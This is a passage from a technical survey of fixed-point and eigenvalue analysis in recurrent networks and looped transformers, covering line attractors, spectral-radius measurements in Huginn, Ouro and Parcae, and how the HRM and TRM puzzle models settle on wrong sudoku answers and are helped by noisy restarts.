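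They set the input to zero and found about 500 approximate fixed points. At each, the average squared change per number was below 10⁻⁸, so a typical number in the state changed by less than 0.0001 per step. The points lay along a nearly straight line, which ran in the direction that the output layer uses to tell positive from negative. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words hardly moved it. Because every point on the line is almost fixed, the state stays where it is until the next informative word arrives. This is called a line attractor, and the network uses it to keep a running total of the evidence.

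The linear approximation shows how this works. Let δ be the state's distance from a nearby fixed point, x the embedding of the latest word, and K the matrix of derivatives of the update with respect to that word. Then

δ(t) = J·δ(t−1) + K·x(t).

A word that the network read k steps before the end contributes JᵏKx to the final state. Splitting J into its eigenvectors turns this into a sum with one term for each eigenvalue λ:

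λᵏ · r · (ℓᵀKx).

The left eigenvector ℓ determines how much of the word's effect enters this term, and the right eigenvector r is the direction in which the state stores it. The factor λᵏ gives the share that remains after k more words. The time constant 1/|ln|λ|| is the number of steps a decaying term takes to shrink to 37% of its starting size. It is about 9.5 steps for λ = 0.9, 99.5 for 0.99 and 1,000 for 0.999.

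In the Yelp network, the slowest term had a time constant of about 1,000 words and the next two about 100, while the others faded faster. The average review has about 175 words, so only a few terms can carry information from the start of a review to its end. For the slowest term, ℓ separated positive from negative words and r pointed along the line.

This explanation has gaps. The linear approximation predicts the next state with about 10% error, but the errors accumulate over a review, and the linearized network classifies much less accurately than the original. A running total also ignores word order, so it can't explain how a network would handle "not bad". On Yelp, the gated networks reached 95.1% to 95.8% accuracy, against 93.4% for a model that ignores word order. The line therefore seems to explain most of the networks' performance, and Maheswaranathan and colleagues suspect that another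 mechanism handles negation.

Changing the linear approximation as the state moves can limit the accumulating error. In 2021, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo built this into training with a model called a Jacobian switching linear dynamical system. They train a recurrent network together with a second network that proposes a fixed point for the current state. The Jacobian at that point gives the linear map for the next step, and training encourages the linear and nonlinear updates to agree.

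### When the linear approximation can be trusted

The Hartman–Grobman theorem gives a condition under which a linear approximation shows the right kind of behaviour near a fixed point. Suppose that F is smooth near h*, and that J at h* is invertible and has no eigenvalue of magnitude 1. Mathematicians call such a fixed point hyperbolic. Then there is a continuous and reversible change of coordinates φ near h* such that

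φ(F(h)) = J·φ(h).

Near h*, the real loop is therefore a bent version of the linear one. If the linear loop moves states toward the fixed point along some directions and away from it along others, the real loop does the same along matching curved paths. The theorem doesn't give the size of the region around h* where this holds, and the bending can change distances and angles.

Labovich notes that much less follows from the eigenvalues outside the hyperbolic case. A perfect line attractor is not hyperbolic, because movement along the line has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The sentiment networks only approximate a perfect line attractor. Their slow points are a further problem, because the state still moves a little there and the linear approximation leaves out this movement. Along a direction with an eigenvalue near 1, a movement of 0.0001 per step adds up to about 0.1 after 1,000 steps.

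Looped transformers with outer normalization, such as Huginn and Ouro, also fail the condition that J be invertible. Normalization rescales each token's vector to a standard size, so small changes to the old state can't change the size of the new one, and J has an eigenvalue of 0 for each token. This can be fixed by applying the theorem only to states that already have the standard size, as every state does after the first loop.

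### One map for each prompt

In one respect, the method suits looped transformers better than the networks Sussillo and Barak designed it for. A sentiment network receives a new word at every step, so a search with the input set to zero uses a different map from the one the network runs on a real review. In a looped transformer without step numbers, the prompt stays constant, so the search can use the map the model runs.

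Researchers already use the method with constant inputs other than zero. *Association-sensory spatiotemporal hierarchy and functional gradient-regularised recurrent neural network* (2025) describes recurrent networks that receive a vector specifying the task condition. The search held this vector constant and found about 1,000 slow points per epoch. The analysis then used the largest eigenvalue at each of the 100 slowest points.

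A network with a few task conditions needs only a few such searches, but a looped language model has a different map for almost every prompt. The 500 points in the sentiment network all belonged to one map, so the line through them was a path along which the state could move. Searching a looped model on 500 prompts might find 500 fixed points, each belonging to a different map. A line through those points would show how the settled state varies with the prompt, but the loop would never move along it. States from prompts of different lengths also have different numbers of dimensions, so they need further processing before they can be plotted together.

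The formula for the fixed point's sensitivity to the input, (I − J)⁻¹·∂F/∂x, partly makes up for this. It can be used to predict which small changes to an embedded prompt move the settled state most, and in which direction, with the same kind of linear solve used to train a deep equilibrium model. But replacing one word with another isn't a small change to its embedding. The formula also describes only how a single fixed point moves, so it can't be used to predict that an edited prompt will send the state to a different one. Researchers would need to check the predictions by running the loop on the edited prompt.

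Ouro is an exception because it has no input injection, so the prompt only sets the starting state. All prompts of the same length therefore share one map, and one set of fixed points would cover them all. This makes Ouro the closest match to the sentiment networks among the four looped language models, though it is also the one that keeps drifting.

### Half a million dimensions, one token at a time

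For a prompt of 100 tokens, Huginn's Jacobian has 2.8 × 10¹¹ entries, which would take up 1.1 terabytes at four bytes each. Computing its eigenvalues would also be slow, because standard algorithms take time proportional to the cube of the number of rows.

Causal attention, in which tokens attend only to themselves and earlier ones, makes the problem much smaller. Let J(s, r) be the block of J that describes how token r's state affects token s's next state. When r comes after s, this block is zero, which makes J block lower-triangular. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of the determinants of its diagonal blocks, so

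det(J − λI) = det(J(1,1) − λI) · det(J(2,2) − λI) · …

The eigenvalues of J are the values of λ that make this product zero, so they are the eigenvalues of the diagonal blocks, one block for each token. *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers* (Buehlmaier, 2026) proves this and confirms it in a small model, where the two sets of eigenvalues agreed to within 4 × 10⁻⁸. The result also holds for a loop with several layers, because a product of block lower-triangular matrices is also block lower-triangular.

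Each of Huginn's diagonal blocks would have 5,280² entries (about 2.8 × 10⁷) and take up 112 megabytes. The 100 blocks together contain 1% of the entries in J, and finding their eigenvalues takes roughly a ten-thousandth as long as finding J's. To compute one block, a program can hold the earlier tokens constant and pass a small disturbance through the loop in each of the 5,280 directions. Doing this for all tokens takes about as much computation as running 5,280 loops on the whole prompt, which is a lot, but feasible.

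The same structure simplifies the search for fixed points. The first token's fixed point doesn't depend on any other token, so a program can search for it in 5,280 dimensions. With the first token held there, the program can search for the second token's fixed point, and so on. Huang and colleagues' method of sharing final keys and values runs the loops in a similar order. However, an error at an early token affects all later searches. The number of fixed points can also grow exponentially with the length of the prompt. If every token had two possible fixed points for each setting of the earlier tokens, a prompt of 100 tokens would have 2¹⁰⁰ fixed points, and the search could only sample them.

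This shortcut doesn't work if tokens can attend in both directions, as they usually can in models that solve puzzles such as sudoku, because every block of J can then be nonzero.

It also has a limitation for language models. The diagonal blocks leave out all communication between tokens, so this communication shows up in the eigenvectors and not in the eigenvalues. Suppose an eigenvalue comes only from the block of token 40. Its right eigenvector is zero at tokens 1 to 39 and usually nonzero from token 40 onwards, because a disturbance at token 40 can affect later tokens. Its left eigenvector can be nonzero only at tokens 1 to 40, and it shows which disturbances at earlier tokens feed into the one at token 40. In a sentiment network, eigenvectors describe how an earlier word affects the state at a later time, whereas here they describe how one position affects another while the loop runs.

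Disturbances can also grow for many loops as they pass from token to token, even if every eigenvalue is well below 1. Take a chain of tokens, each with a single number as its state, and let

h(s) ← 0.5·h(s) + h(s−1).

Suppose each loop sets a token's state to half its old value plus the previous token's old value. All the eigenvalues of this update are 0.5. If the first token's state changes by 1, the change reaches the eleventh token at loop 10, grows to about 180 around loop 20, and doesn't fall below 0.0001 until around loop 60. At loop 32, the average number of loops in Huginn's training, it is still about 15. If the previous token's value is multiplied by 0.2 before it is added, the change at the eleventh token never exceeds 0.00002. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so they aren't enough to tell whether a disturbance will have faded by the time the model stops.

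### What researchers have measured so far

Blayney and colleagues computed the Jacobian's eigenvalues for looped blocks with random weights. In pre-norm blocks, input injection moved the eigenvalues inside the circle of radius 1. For the trained language models, however, they measured only the linear part, A.

Labovich used power iteration to measure the spectral radius of the full loop in trained sudoku models. This method repeatedly multiplies a random vector by J and rescales it, without ever writing J out. The direction with the largest eigenvalue eventually dominates, and its growth per step approaches the spectral radius. The models with outer normalization had radii of 0.89 to 0.96, which correspond to time constants of about 9 to 25 loops.

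Buehlmaier's work on a small variant of Parcae is the closest match to Sussillo and Barak's method. Each loop in this model multiplies the old state by a factor called the carry and then adds the output of a transformer block. For each of five values of the carry, Buehlmaier took ten random sets of weights and ran the loop until one more pass changed the state by less than a billionth of its size. The state had 16 tokens with 32 numbers each, which is small enough to write out the whole Jacobian.

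| Carry | Runs that settled | Mean spectral radius |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9 of 10 | 0.841 |
| 0.50 | 9 of 10 | 0.896 |
| 0.70 | 8 of 10 | 0.947 |
| 0.90 | 8 of 10 | 0.974 |
| 0.95 | 8 of 10 | 0.988 |

In every run that settled, the spectral radius was below 1 but the spectral norm was above 1. The norm averaged 1.88 at a carry of 0.3 and 1.07 at 0.9. The fixed points were therefore stable, although some disturbances grew at first. The links between tokens were weak in this model, so much of this growth probably came from within individual tokens' blocks. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad remark that the Jacobian's norm is generally below 1 in their Attractor Models, which would rule out even temporary growth near the fixed point.

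Buehlmaier also proves that the carry is an eigenvalue of J. Layer normalization subtracts the mean of each token's numbers, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the block's output. Only the carry acts on this constant, so the spectral radius of J can't be smaller than the carry. The original Parcae uses a normalization that doesn't subtract the mean, so the proof doesn't cover it.

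The distance between the spectral radius and 1 also depended on width. At a carry of 0.9, it shrank by about a third each time the width doubled, from 32 up to 256 dimensions per token. At a carry of 0.3, it stayed near 0.10. Results from very small models may therefore be too optimistic for wide models with a high carry.

Training on a task that required copying a symbol across several positions lowered the spectral radius on two test inputs from 0.84 to 0.72 and 0.73. It also reduced the number of loops needed to settle from 104 to between 56 and 64. But the model answered correctly only when run for within a few loops of the 8 used in training, so an analysis of its fixed point would miss how it produced the answer. This weakness seems related to what *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?* (2026) calls "tail blindness".

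### A penalty and a noise test on larger models

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, estimated the spectral radius of Ouro 1.4B to reduce it. They fine-tuned the model on 400,000 maths problems with varying numbers of loops and added the squared estimate to the training loss. Calculating the eigenvalues directly would have required too much compute, so they used a single step of power iteration at whatever state the model had reached. Their method, STARS, improved average accuracy across five sets of maths problems.

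| Model | 4 loops | 8 loops |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B | 67.4% | 55.1% |
| With ordinary fine-tuning | 70.5% | 53.0% |
| With STARS | 74.2% | 65.6% |

The method slowed the decline beyond four loops but didn't stop it, so many of the correct answers at four loops can't have been at fixed points. Ouro's design also limits the method, because Ouro has no input injection and a contraction without it would erase the prompt.

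Yang and colleagues report that small models trained on four-digit addition, also without injection, reached 100% accuracy at every number of loops they tested. This doesn't contradict Labovich's theorem, because predicting a digit only requires choosing among a few fixed points. A simpler penalty on the distance between successive states had little effect. The search for fixed points minimizes the same distance, but it does so by changing the state, whereas training changed the weights.

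It isn't clear that the penalty acts on the spectral radius. Yang and colleagues concede that the estimate is noisy for individual examples, but argue that it points in the right direction on average. However, an estimate from a single step can also be systematically wrong. Suppose a state has 528,000 numbers, and each loop multiplies disturbances by 1.2 in one direction and by 0.5 in all others. A random vector has almost no component in the growing direction, so the estimate after one step is about 0.5. That direction would take around eight steps to show up in the estimate, and averaging over many examples wouldn't help. The estimate can also be too high. For the two-by-two matrix from the beginning, with 0.5 on the diagonal and 10 in the upper right corner, one step from the vector (0, 1) gives about 1.0, twice the true radius. The penalty may therefore mainly reduce how much the loop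 stretches disturbances on average, much as Bai and colleagues' penalty on the Frobenius norm does.

In *Beyond Depth Truncation*, Dau, Khuat and Nguyen (2026) measured how a disturbance to the state changed from loop to loop, without using the Jacobian. Partway through a run, they added random noise 10% the size of the state. In Huginn, the disturbance was multiplied by an average of 0.892 per loop, which halves it about every six loops. Huginn's steps also fell from 92% to 1.9% of the state's size over 32 loops, a factor of about 0.88 per loop, so the two measurements agree well.

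The noise grew in all the other models. The average factor per layer was 1.011 and 1.060 in two ordinary transformers, and 1.067 in Sona, a recurrent model with 543 million parameters that had always trained at the same depth. After another 1,000 training steps, Sona's factor was 1.053 if the depth varied and 1.069 if it stayed constant. Varying the depth for 1,000 steps therefore didn't make Sona's loop shrink the noise.

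Dau and colleagues' test with random noise supports the claim that Huginn's loop usually dampens disturbances, which is weaker than their conclusion that Huginn has learned a contraction. A contraction has to shrink every possible disturbance, and random noise mainly tests the average one. In a state of 528,000 numbers, a single direction that grew by 5% per loop would need about 40 loops to overtake noise that otherwise shrank to 0.892 times its size each loop.

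This factor is related to the largest Lyapunov exponent, the long-run average of the logarithm of the factor by which a small disturbance grows per step. The logarithm of 0.892 is about −0.11, and a negative exponent means small disturbances die out. However, noise of 10% isn't very small, and 32 loops may be too few to show the long-run average. No published study appears to have computed a full set of Lyapunov exponents for Huginn, Ouro or TRM.

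### The search that is still missing

Also, no published study appears to have minimized q on a looped language model, collected fixed and slow points from many starting states, and interpreted the eigenvectors. Existing studies mostly run the loop and examine the final state. This can find only fixed points that attract the state, so it gives no information about loops that don't settle.

In Buehlmaier's experiments, the state was still moving after 20,000 loops in one or two of every ten runs, and the eigenvalue measurements exclude these runs because they have no settled state. Yet Buehlmaier proves that every one of these loops has a fixed point, which minimizing q might find. If J had a complex pair of eigenvalues there with magnitude slightly above 1, this would suggest that the state spirals away from the fixed point until the loop's nonlinearity stops it from moving further out. The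 damping used by Movahedi and colleagues could also reach some of these fixed points.

The same approach could be tried on Ouro. Because of its outer normalization, Brouwer's theorem guarantees at least one fixed point for every prompt length, as it does for some deep equilibrium models. Ouro's drift therefore can't be due to the absence of fixed points. Either they repel the state, or they attract it too slowly for it to settle within 128 loops, or the state starts in a region from which it doesn't reach them. The eigenvalues at the fixed points would help to distinguish these explanations. For Huginn, a good test case is the token "3" in the omelette question, whose state circled in the plots by Geiping and colleagues. If the states of the earlier tokens have settled, researchers could hold them constant and search for this token's fixed point in only 5,280 dimensions.

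Such a search would need more numerical precision than language models normally use. Many run in 16-bit formats that keep only two or three significant digits, so rounding errors could easily exceed the change of 0.0001 per number that Maheswaranathan and colleagues allowed. The search would also need a much stricter criterion than the one used in the studies that count a state as settled while it still changes by a few per cent per loop.

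A line attractor may be less likely in a looped transformer than in a recurrent sentiment network. The sentiment network has to keep a running total because it receives each word only once. A looped transformer can attend to every word again in each loop, so it has less need to store evidence in a slow direction. Such a direction could still be useful for keeping an intermediate result during a long calculation.

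Jacobian switching models don't seem to have been adapted either. They would need a network that predicts a nearby fixed point for each prompt and state. Huang and colleagues' student network does part of this by predicting the final state from the prompt, but it loses a lot of accuracy on GSM8K, which suggests that it would often give the wrong point to linearize around.

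## What happens when a small puzzle-solving model settles on a wrong answer?

A looped network can have several fixed points for the same input, and some of them can correspond to wrong answers. Researchers have reported this in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM). When one of these models gets stuck on a wrong answer, running it longer sometimes helps, but restarting it from a slightly different state tends to help more.

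### Two states in nested loops

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Wang, Li and colleagues introduced HRM, a network with 27 million parameters that learns a type of puzzle from about 1,000 examples. HRM keeps two states, each with one vector per cell of the puzzle. The high-level state z_H holds the current answer, and the low-level state z_L holds working information. A separate four-layer transformer updates each state. The transformer for z_L receives the sum of z_L, z_H and the embedded puzzle, while the one for z_H receives the sum of z_L and z_H.

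One round updates z_L twice and z_H once, then repeats this sequence, for six updates in total. An output layer then reads the answer from z_H. Training compares this answer with the solution after every round and adjusts the weights, a method called deep supervision. The next round continues from the states the last one reached, for up to 16 rounds, so the loop map F is one whole round.

Accounts differ on which states carry over from one round to the next. The pseudocode in *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) carries over both z_H and z_L, whereas *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) describes a version that resets z_L. In the reset version, only z_H would have to stay constant for the loop to be at a fixed point.

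HRM's training backpropagates through only the last update of each state. Wang and colleagues justified this with the same simplified equilibrium gradient that Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad use, which assumes that the states have reached a fixed point. Jolicoeur-Martineau objects that only four updates come before these last ones, and that the states were still changing noticeably even in the longer run that Wang and colleagues show as evidence.

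Jolicoeur-Martineau's own model, TRM, doesn't assume that the updates reach a fixed point. In each round, a single two-layer network runs through the same sequence three times, updating the working state six times and then the answer once. Training backpropagates through all seven updates of the last sequence. Doing this instead of using HRM's shortcut raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard sudokus, from 56.5% to 87.4%. Replacing the updates with a fixed-point solver slowed training and lowered accuracy, so Jolicoeur-Martineau concludes that reaching a fixed point isn't essential.

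| Model | Parameters | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Hard | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 27M | 55.0% | 74.5% | 40.3% | 5.0% |
| TRM with attention | 7M | 74.7% | 85.3% | 44.6% | 7.8% |
| TRM without attention | 5M for sudoku, 19M otherwise | 87.4% | 0.0% | 29.6% | 2.4% |

The version of TRM that does best on sudoku replaces attention with an MLP that mixes all the cells, so it isn't a transformer. Several of the studies of wrong answers use this version, and their sudoku results may therefore not carry over to looped transformers.

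Splitting the model into a fast and a slow network seems to matter little. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) reports that HRM performed about as well with one eight-layer network as with two four-layer ones. Keeping the answer separate from the working state did help TRM, whose sudoku accuracy fell to 71.9% when it carried only one state.

### A wrong grid that no single change improves

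A sudoku solution has each digit from 1 to 9 exactly once in every row, column and three-by-three box. The grid below is the solution of a Sudoku-Extreme puzzle that Huang, Geng and Kolter (2026), in *Equilibrium Reasoners*, use as an example. A star follows each digit that the puzzle gives:

```
8  5* 2  | 9  4  3  | 7* 1  6
4  6  3* | 1  8* 7  | 5  9* 2
7  1  9* | 2* 6* 5  | 3  8  4*
2  7  8* | 5  1* 4  | 9  6* 3
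3  9  6  | 7  2  8  | 1  4  5*
1  4* 5  | 6  3  9  | 2* 7  8
5  8  1* | 3  7  6* | 4  2  9
9* 2  4  | 8* 5  1* | 6  3* 7
6  3* 7  | 4  9* 2  | 8  5  1
```

Ren and Liu measure how wrong a grid is by counting surplus digits. If a digit appears twice in a row, column or box, that adds one conflict, and if it appears three times, that adds two. Suppose a model gets everything right except the first row:

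| First row | Conflicts | Best single change |
|---|---|---|
| 2 5 8 9 4 3 7 1 6 | 2 | raises the count to 3 |
| 2 5 2 9 4 3 7 1 6 | 3 | lowers the count to 0 |
| 8 5 2 9 4 3 7 1 6 | 0 | none needed |

In the first grid, the 8 and the 2 are swapped. Column 1 now has two 2s and column 3 has two 8s, but every row and box is still complete. Changing the first 2 back to 8 repairs column 1 but puts two 8s in the row and two in the box. Every other single change also adds conflicts, so a program that accepted only improvements would stop here. The second grid has more conflicts, but the program could solve it in one step.

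HRM and TRM can change many cells in one round, so neither model has to keep its first grid. Their answers fill every cell, so an unfinished answer looks like a complete grid with mistakes. Researchers have to run more rounds to tell a stable wrong answer from an unfinished one. Even then, a constant grid doesn't prove that the state has stopped changing, because the state can move without changing the most likely digit in any cell.

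John Hopfield's *Searching for memories, Sudoku, implicit check-bits* describes an older sudoku network that made the distinction easier. The network has a unit for each combination of row, column and digit. A user adds a guess to the puzzle, lets the network settle, and then checks a quantity E. If E reaches 81 and every unit is at 0 or 1, the grid is the solution. If E stays below 81, the guess was wrong. If E reaches 81 but some units lie between 0 and 1, the result is inconclusive. HRM and TRM have no built-in equivalent of E.

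### Correct answers lost and wrong answers kept

HRM doesn't always keep a correct answer. Ren and Liu gave it sudokus with only one row or one cell missing, and it often solved them in the first rounds, then changed to a wrong answer. Its answers stayed stable on only about 75% of such puzzles. In rarer cases, it never solved a puzzle with a single empty cell. HRM can fail this way because it generates the whole grid anew and can overwrite the puzzle's given digits.

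HRM kept the solutions it found on the hard puzzles it was trained for. Ren and Liu think it failed on easy puzzles because training on hard puzzles alone included too few nearly finished grids. Early stopping may contribute, because training drops a puzzle once the model predicts that it is solved. When Ren and Liu also trained HRM on copies of the puzzles with extra digits filled in, the failures on easy puzzles disappeared and accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme rose from 55.0% to 59.9%.

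Ren and Liu used principal component analysis to plot the path of the model's state. On hard puzzles, some failed runs wandered or oscillated, while others converged to a fixed point with a wrong grid. Successful runs either reached the solution within a few rounds or stayed near a wrong answer for many rounds before jumping to the right one. The average error over all puzzles fell smoothly from round to round, but the error on a single puzzle usually stayed flat and then dropped suddenly.

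A basin is the set of starting states from which the loop ends at the same attractor, so a plot of one path can't show that there are separate basins. Ren and Liu took a puzzle that HRM solved only after lingering near a wrong answer, started the model from many points in the plane of the plot, and drew the first step from each. The points fell into two regions with a clear boundary. From the region around the correct state, HRM reached the solution in one or two rounds. From the other region, it stayed near the wrong answer for a varying number of rounds, sometimes for the whole run.

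This is much better evidence than a picture of one path, though the plane covers only two directions in a state of more than 41,000 numbers (81 cells with 512 numbers each). It is also a problem for the claim that the wrong answer is an attractor. HRM's loop is deterministic, so a state that converges to an attracting fixed point can't leave it later. If the state stays near the wrong answer for a while and then leaves without any noise, it was probably near a slow point or a saddle, which is a fixed point that attracts nearby states in some directions and repels them in others.

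A saddle would also explain the sudden success. Suppose the state is 0.001 away from the saddle in a repelling direction, and this distance doubles every round. It is only about 0.03 after five rounds but about 1 after ten. The answer could stay the same for most of those rounds, then change abruptly, even though the state was moving away throughout. Ren and Liu take the sudden drops as a sign that HRM guesses, but the drops would look the same if HRM made steady progress in a direction that didn't yet affect the answer. Searching for the nearby fixed point by minimizing the size of a step, then computing the eigenvalues there, would help distinguish a saddle from an attractor.

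Ren and Liu also calculated the number of conflicts at points in the plane. The wrong answer lay in a shallow dip in this count. Along the straight line from the wrong answer to the correct one, the count rose slightly before falling to zero, as it does on the way from the first grid to the third in the table. They caution that this doesn't show HRM works by minimizing conflicts.

### Periodic activity in the Tiny Recursive Model

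*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* reports similar behaviour in TRM on Sudoku-Extreme. Its first result comes from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each state as a combination of a few features from a large set. TRM formed a hypothesis early, and its features then settled into nearly periodic patterns that mostly stabilized the answer instead of improving it.

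Nearly periodic activity can come from either an orbit or a cyclic fixed point. At a cyclic fixed point, measurements taken after every update would repeat the same pattern each round, so measurements taken once per round would be constant. In an orbit, the once-per-round measurements would keep changing.

The study also found that paths from different starting states separated within the first few steps and then descended into local minima that depended on the start. Failed runs levelled off at a stable high error and stopped exploring. In the same study, adding noise to the starting value of the answer and running TRM several times brought it close to the best published results on Sudoku-Extreme without retraining.

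Adding noise only to the starting state is a fairly clean test for separate basins. All runs on a puzzle use the same loop map, so any lasting difference between their answers must come from the starting state. Runs that are slow to converge can also differ, so the test works only if the runs are long enough.

### Restarts with noise

*Probabilistic Tiny Recursive Model* (Sghaier, Parviz and Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2026) adds noise to TRM's state in every round. Of 100 noisy runs on one puzzle that TRM normally fails, eight reached the correct answer and the other 92 stayed in the same region as the original run. If each run has an 8% chance of reaching the correct answer, the chance that at least one does is 34% with five runs and 88% with 25.

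Restarts are useful only if a program can pick out the right answer among many wrong ones. TRM has a small output, trained for early stopping, that estimates whether the current answer is correct. Sghaier and colleagues raised accuracy on a validation set of logic puzzles from 80.0% to 94.6% by running 100 copies and choosing the answer with the highest estimate. Choosing the most frequent answer gave only 86.2%. At least one run was correct for 96.0% of the puzzles, so choosing by the estimate missed few of the available solutions. Corbett, Sood and colleagues also use the early-stopping output to guide noisy runs in *Boosting Inference with Guided Reasoning*.

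Extra rounds helped much less than extra runs. On a separate test set, TRM solved 62.6% of the puzzles with 16 rounds and 69.4% with 1,600. With the same amount of computation as the 1,600-round run, 100 noisy runs of 16 rounds solved 89.8%. On Sudoku-Extreme, noise raised accuracy from 87.28% to 98.75%.

These gains show that many failed runs could have reached correct answers, but not that those runs had settled at fixed points. Sghaier and colleagues saw failed runs oscillate in a bounded region without converging, and they use "basin" to mean a region where the state stays for several rounds while accuracy stays about the same. The runs with noise also don't follow TRM's own loop, because noise is added in every round. Switching the noise off after a run escapes would show whether the correct state is stable without it.

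Restarts can vary the puzzle or the weights instead of the state. Ren and Liu tried both with HRM because they found no consistent benefit from adding noise to its state. Swapping digits throughout a sudoku, such as all the 1s with all the 2s, gives an equivalent puzzle that HRM treats as new. Taking a majority vote over nine relabelled copies raised accuracy from 55.0% to 73.2%. Using ten versions of HRM saved during training raised it from the same baseline to 64.2%. Combining both methods with the simpler training puzzles raised it to 96.9%.

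Relabelling the puzzle or changing the weights changes the loop map, so the gains from voting aren't evidence that a single map has several basins. A model with exactly one fixed point per puzzle could still benefit from a vote if its errors varied between the copies.

### Training the loop so that solutions attract

Huang, Geng and Kolter try to make correct answers easier to reach. During training, their Equilibrium Reasoner starts each puzzle from random states, and each update includes a little noise and slight damping. The correct answer to a puzzle is the same from every start, so training penalizes starts that lead elsewhere. At test time, the model can run for more rounds or from more starting states. With several starts, the answer comes from the run whose state changes least over the last few rounds.

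The smallest change isn't automatically a sign of the right answer. Suppose that near a fixed point z* the loop shrinks distances by at least a factor L below 1, and let r be the size of the next step from a state z. Then

‖z − z*‖ ≤ ‖z − F(z)‖ + ‖F(z) − F(z*)‖ ≤ r + L·‖z − z*‖,

which gives ‖z − z*‖ ≤ r/(1 − L). With L = 0.9 and r = 0.01, the state is at most 0.1 from the fixed point. But z* may itself give a wrong grid. If it gives the right one, let γ be the smallest lead of a correct digit's score over its strongest rival, and G the most this lead can change per unit of distance. The state z is then also certain to give the right grid if

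r < (1 − L)·γ/G.

In ordinary TRM, choosing the run with the smallest change could do worse than a majority vote, because runs also settled on wrong answers. Huang, Geng and Kolter found that when the model was trained with random starts and noise, this method did at least as well as a majority vote.

The table shows where the accuracy gains came from. Maze-Unique contains only mazes with a single shortest path.

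| Model and test | Sudoku-Extreme | Maze-Unique |
|---|---|---|
| Model like TRM, 16 rounds | 84.8% | 44.9% |
| Trained with random starts | 86.0% | 68.6% |
| Trained with random starts and noise | 86.4% | 82.2% |
| The same, 64 rounds | 93.0% | 88.9% |
| The same, 64 rounds and 128 starts | 99.8% | 93.0% |

The new training raised accuracy by a large amount on mazes but by only 1.6 points on sudoku. Most of the gain on sudoku came from extra computation at test time, and Sghaier and colleagues came close to the same accuracy without retraining.

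Some answers that were wrong after 16 rounds were just unfinished. On a smaller sudoku test, the Equilibrium Reasoner's accuracy rose from 84.3% at 16 rounds to 96.1% at 1,024, which removed about three quarters of its errors. Going from 16 to 1,600 rounds removed only about an eighth of TRM's errors on the logic puzzles in the validation set. The two tests use different puzzles, but the gap suggests that a much larger share of TRM's errors were stuck.

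Huang, Geng and Kolter plotted runs from 512 random starts on 256 sudokus and distinguished four cases: no correct attractor, correct and wrong attractors side by side, a correct attractor that few starts reach, and a correct attractor that most starts reach. More starts help in the second and third cases, but nothing helps in the first. They also count stable regions and small cycles as attractors, so these cases don't require a fixed point.

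### Is the model searching?

*Recursive Reasoning as Attractor Landscape Search* describes TRM as searching a landscape of attractors. The starting-state experiments support the existence of several attracting regions, but "search" fits restarts, where a program generates several candidates and chooses between them, better than it fits a single run. A single run without noise follows one path, and these results don't show that it compares alternatives. "Landscape" is also a loose description of the failures that oscillate, because a state that always moved downhill couldn't return to an earlier height.

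Rodrigues and Kang (2026), in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, instead describe HRM as gradually refining a solution. Setting z_H to zero lowered the share of correct sudoku cells by 6.8 points in the first round and by 26.0 in the last, presumably because the model had no time left to rebuild the answer. Preventing z_H from changing after the first round lowered the share by 9.1 points, while doing the same to z_L had almost no effect. When they replaced z_H with the state from another puzzle, the answer shifted towards that puzzle and even overwrote some of the given digits.

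These results show that z_H holds the sudoku answer, but the averages don't show that the answer improves gradually. If each puzzle jumped to its solution in a different round, freezing the state later would still do less harm on average. The roles were different in mazes. Swapping in another maze's z_L from the fifth round onwards made 43–56% of the valid paths invalid, whereas swapping z_H mattered only at the end.

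Rodrigues and Kang also tested whether HRM uses information about conflicts. A linear classifier could predict from the state with about 90% accuracy whether a row, column or box broke the rules. But removing the directions the classifier used harmed HRM's answers no more than removing random directions. There is no evidence yet that HRM uses those directions to reduce conflicts.

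## Does the fixed point show how the answer was computed?

A puzzle model can settle on a wrong grid, so settling alone is a poor sign that it has solved the problem. Path independence is stricter because it requires every starting state to lead to the same result. Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, proposed that networks with this property make better use of extra iterations on problems harder than those in their training. They compare these networks with gradient descent on a convex (bowl-shaped) function, which reaches the same minimum from any start, so a more difficult function only needs more steps. By contrast, a weather simulation depends on its starting conditions, and running it for longer doesn't improve the forecast for a given day.

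### Path independence and harder problems

Anil and colleagues measure path independence with an asymptotic alignment score. They run the network on a batch of inputs from its usual starting state, often zero, and save the final states. Then they run each input again, starting from the final state of a different input. The score is the average cosine similarity between the two final states for each input, with a maximum of 1.

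One example is a loop on two numbers, with e = (1, 0) for one input and e = (0, 1) for another. Under h ← 0.5·h + e, the first input converges to (2, 0) from any start, so the score (the cosine similarity between end states from different starts) is 1. Under h ← h + e, ten loops from zero take the first input to (10, 0) and the second to (0, 10). Restarting the first input from (0, 10) for ten loops gives (10, 10), whose cosine similarity with (10, 0) is only 0.71.

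A score based on a few restarts might miss unusual starting states, so Anil and colleagues used an optimizer to search for starting states that would lead to a different end state. The networks had trained on mazes of 9 × 9 cells and prefix sums of 32 digits, and the test used larger mazes and longer prefix sums.

| Test | Network | Score | Accuracy | Score from worst start | Accuracy from worst start |
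|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 × 13 mazes | path-dependent | 0.32 | 87.1% | 0.09 | 0% |
| 13 × 13 mazes | path-independent | 1.00 | 100% | 1.00 | 100% |
| 64-digit prefix sums | path-dependent | 0.62 | 66.7% | 0.18 | 0% |
| 64-digit prefix sums | path-independent | 0.99 | 100% | 0.99 | 100% |

Across many networks with different depths, solvers and training methods, those with higher scores were more accurate, provided they ran for enough iterations. Path-dependent networks got worse with more iterations, even on problems of the size they had trained on.

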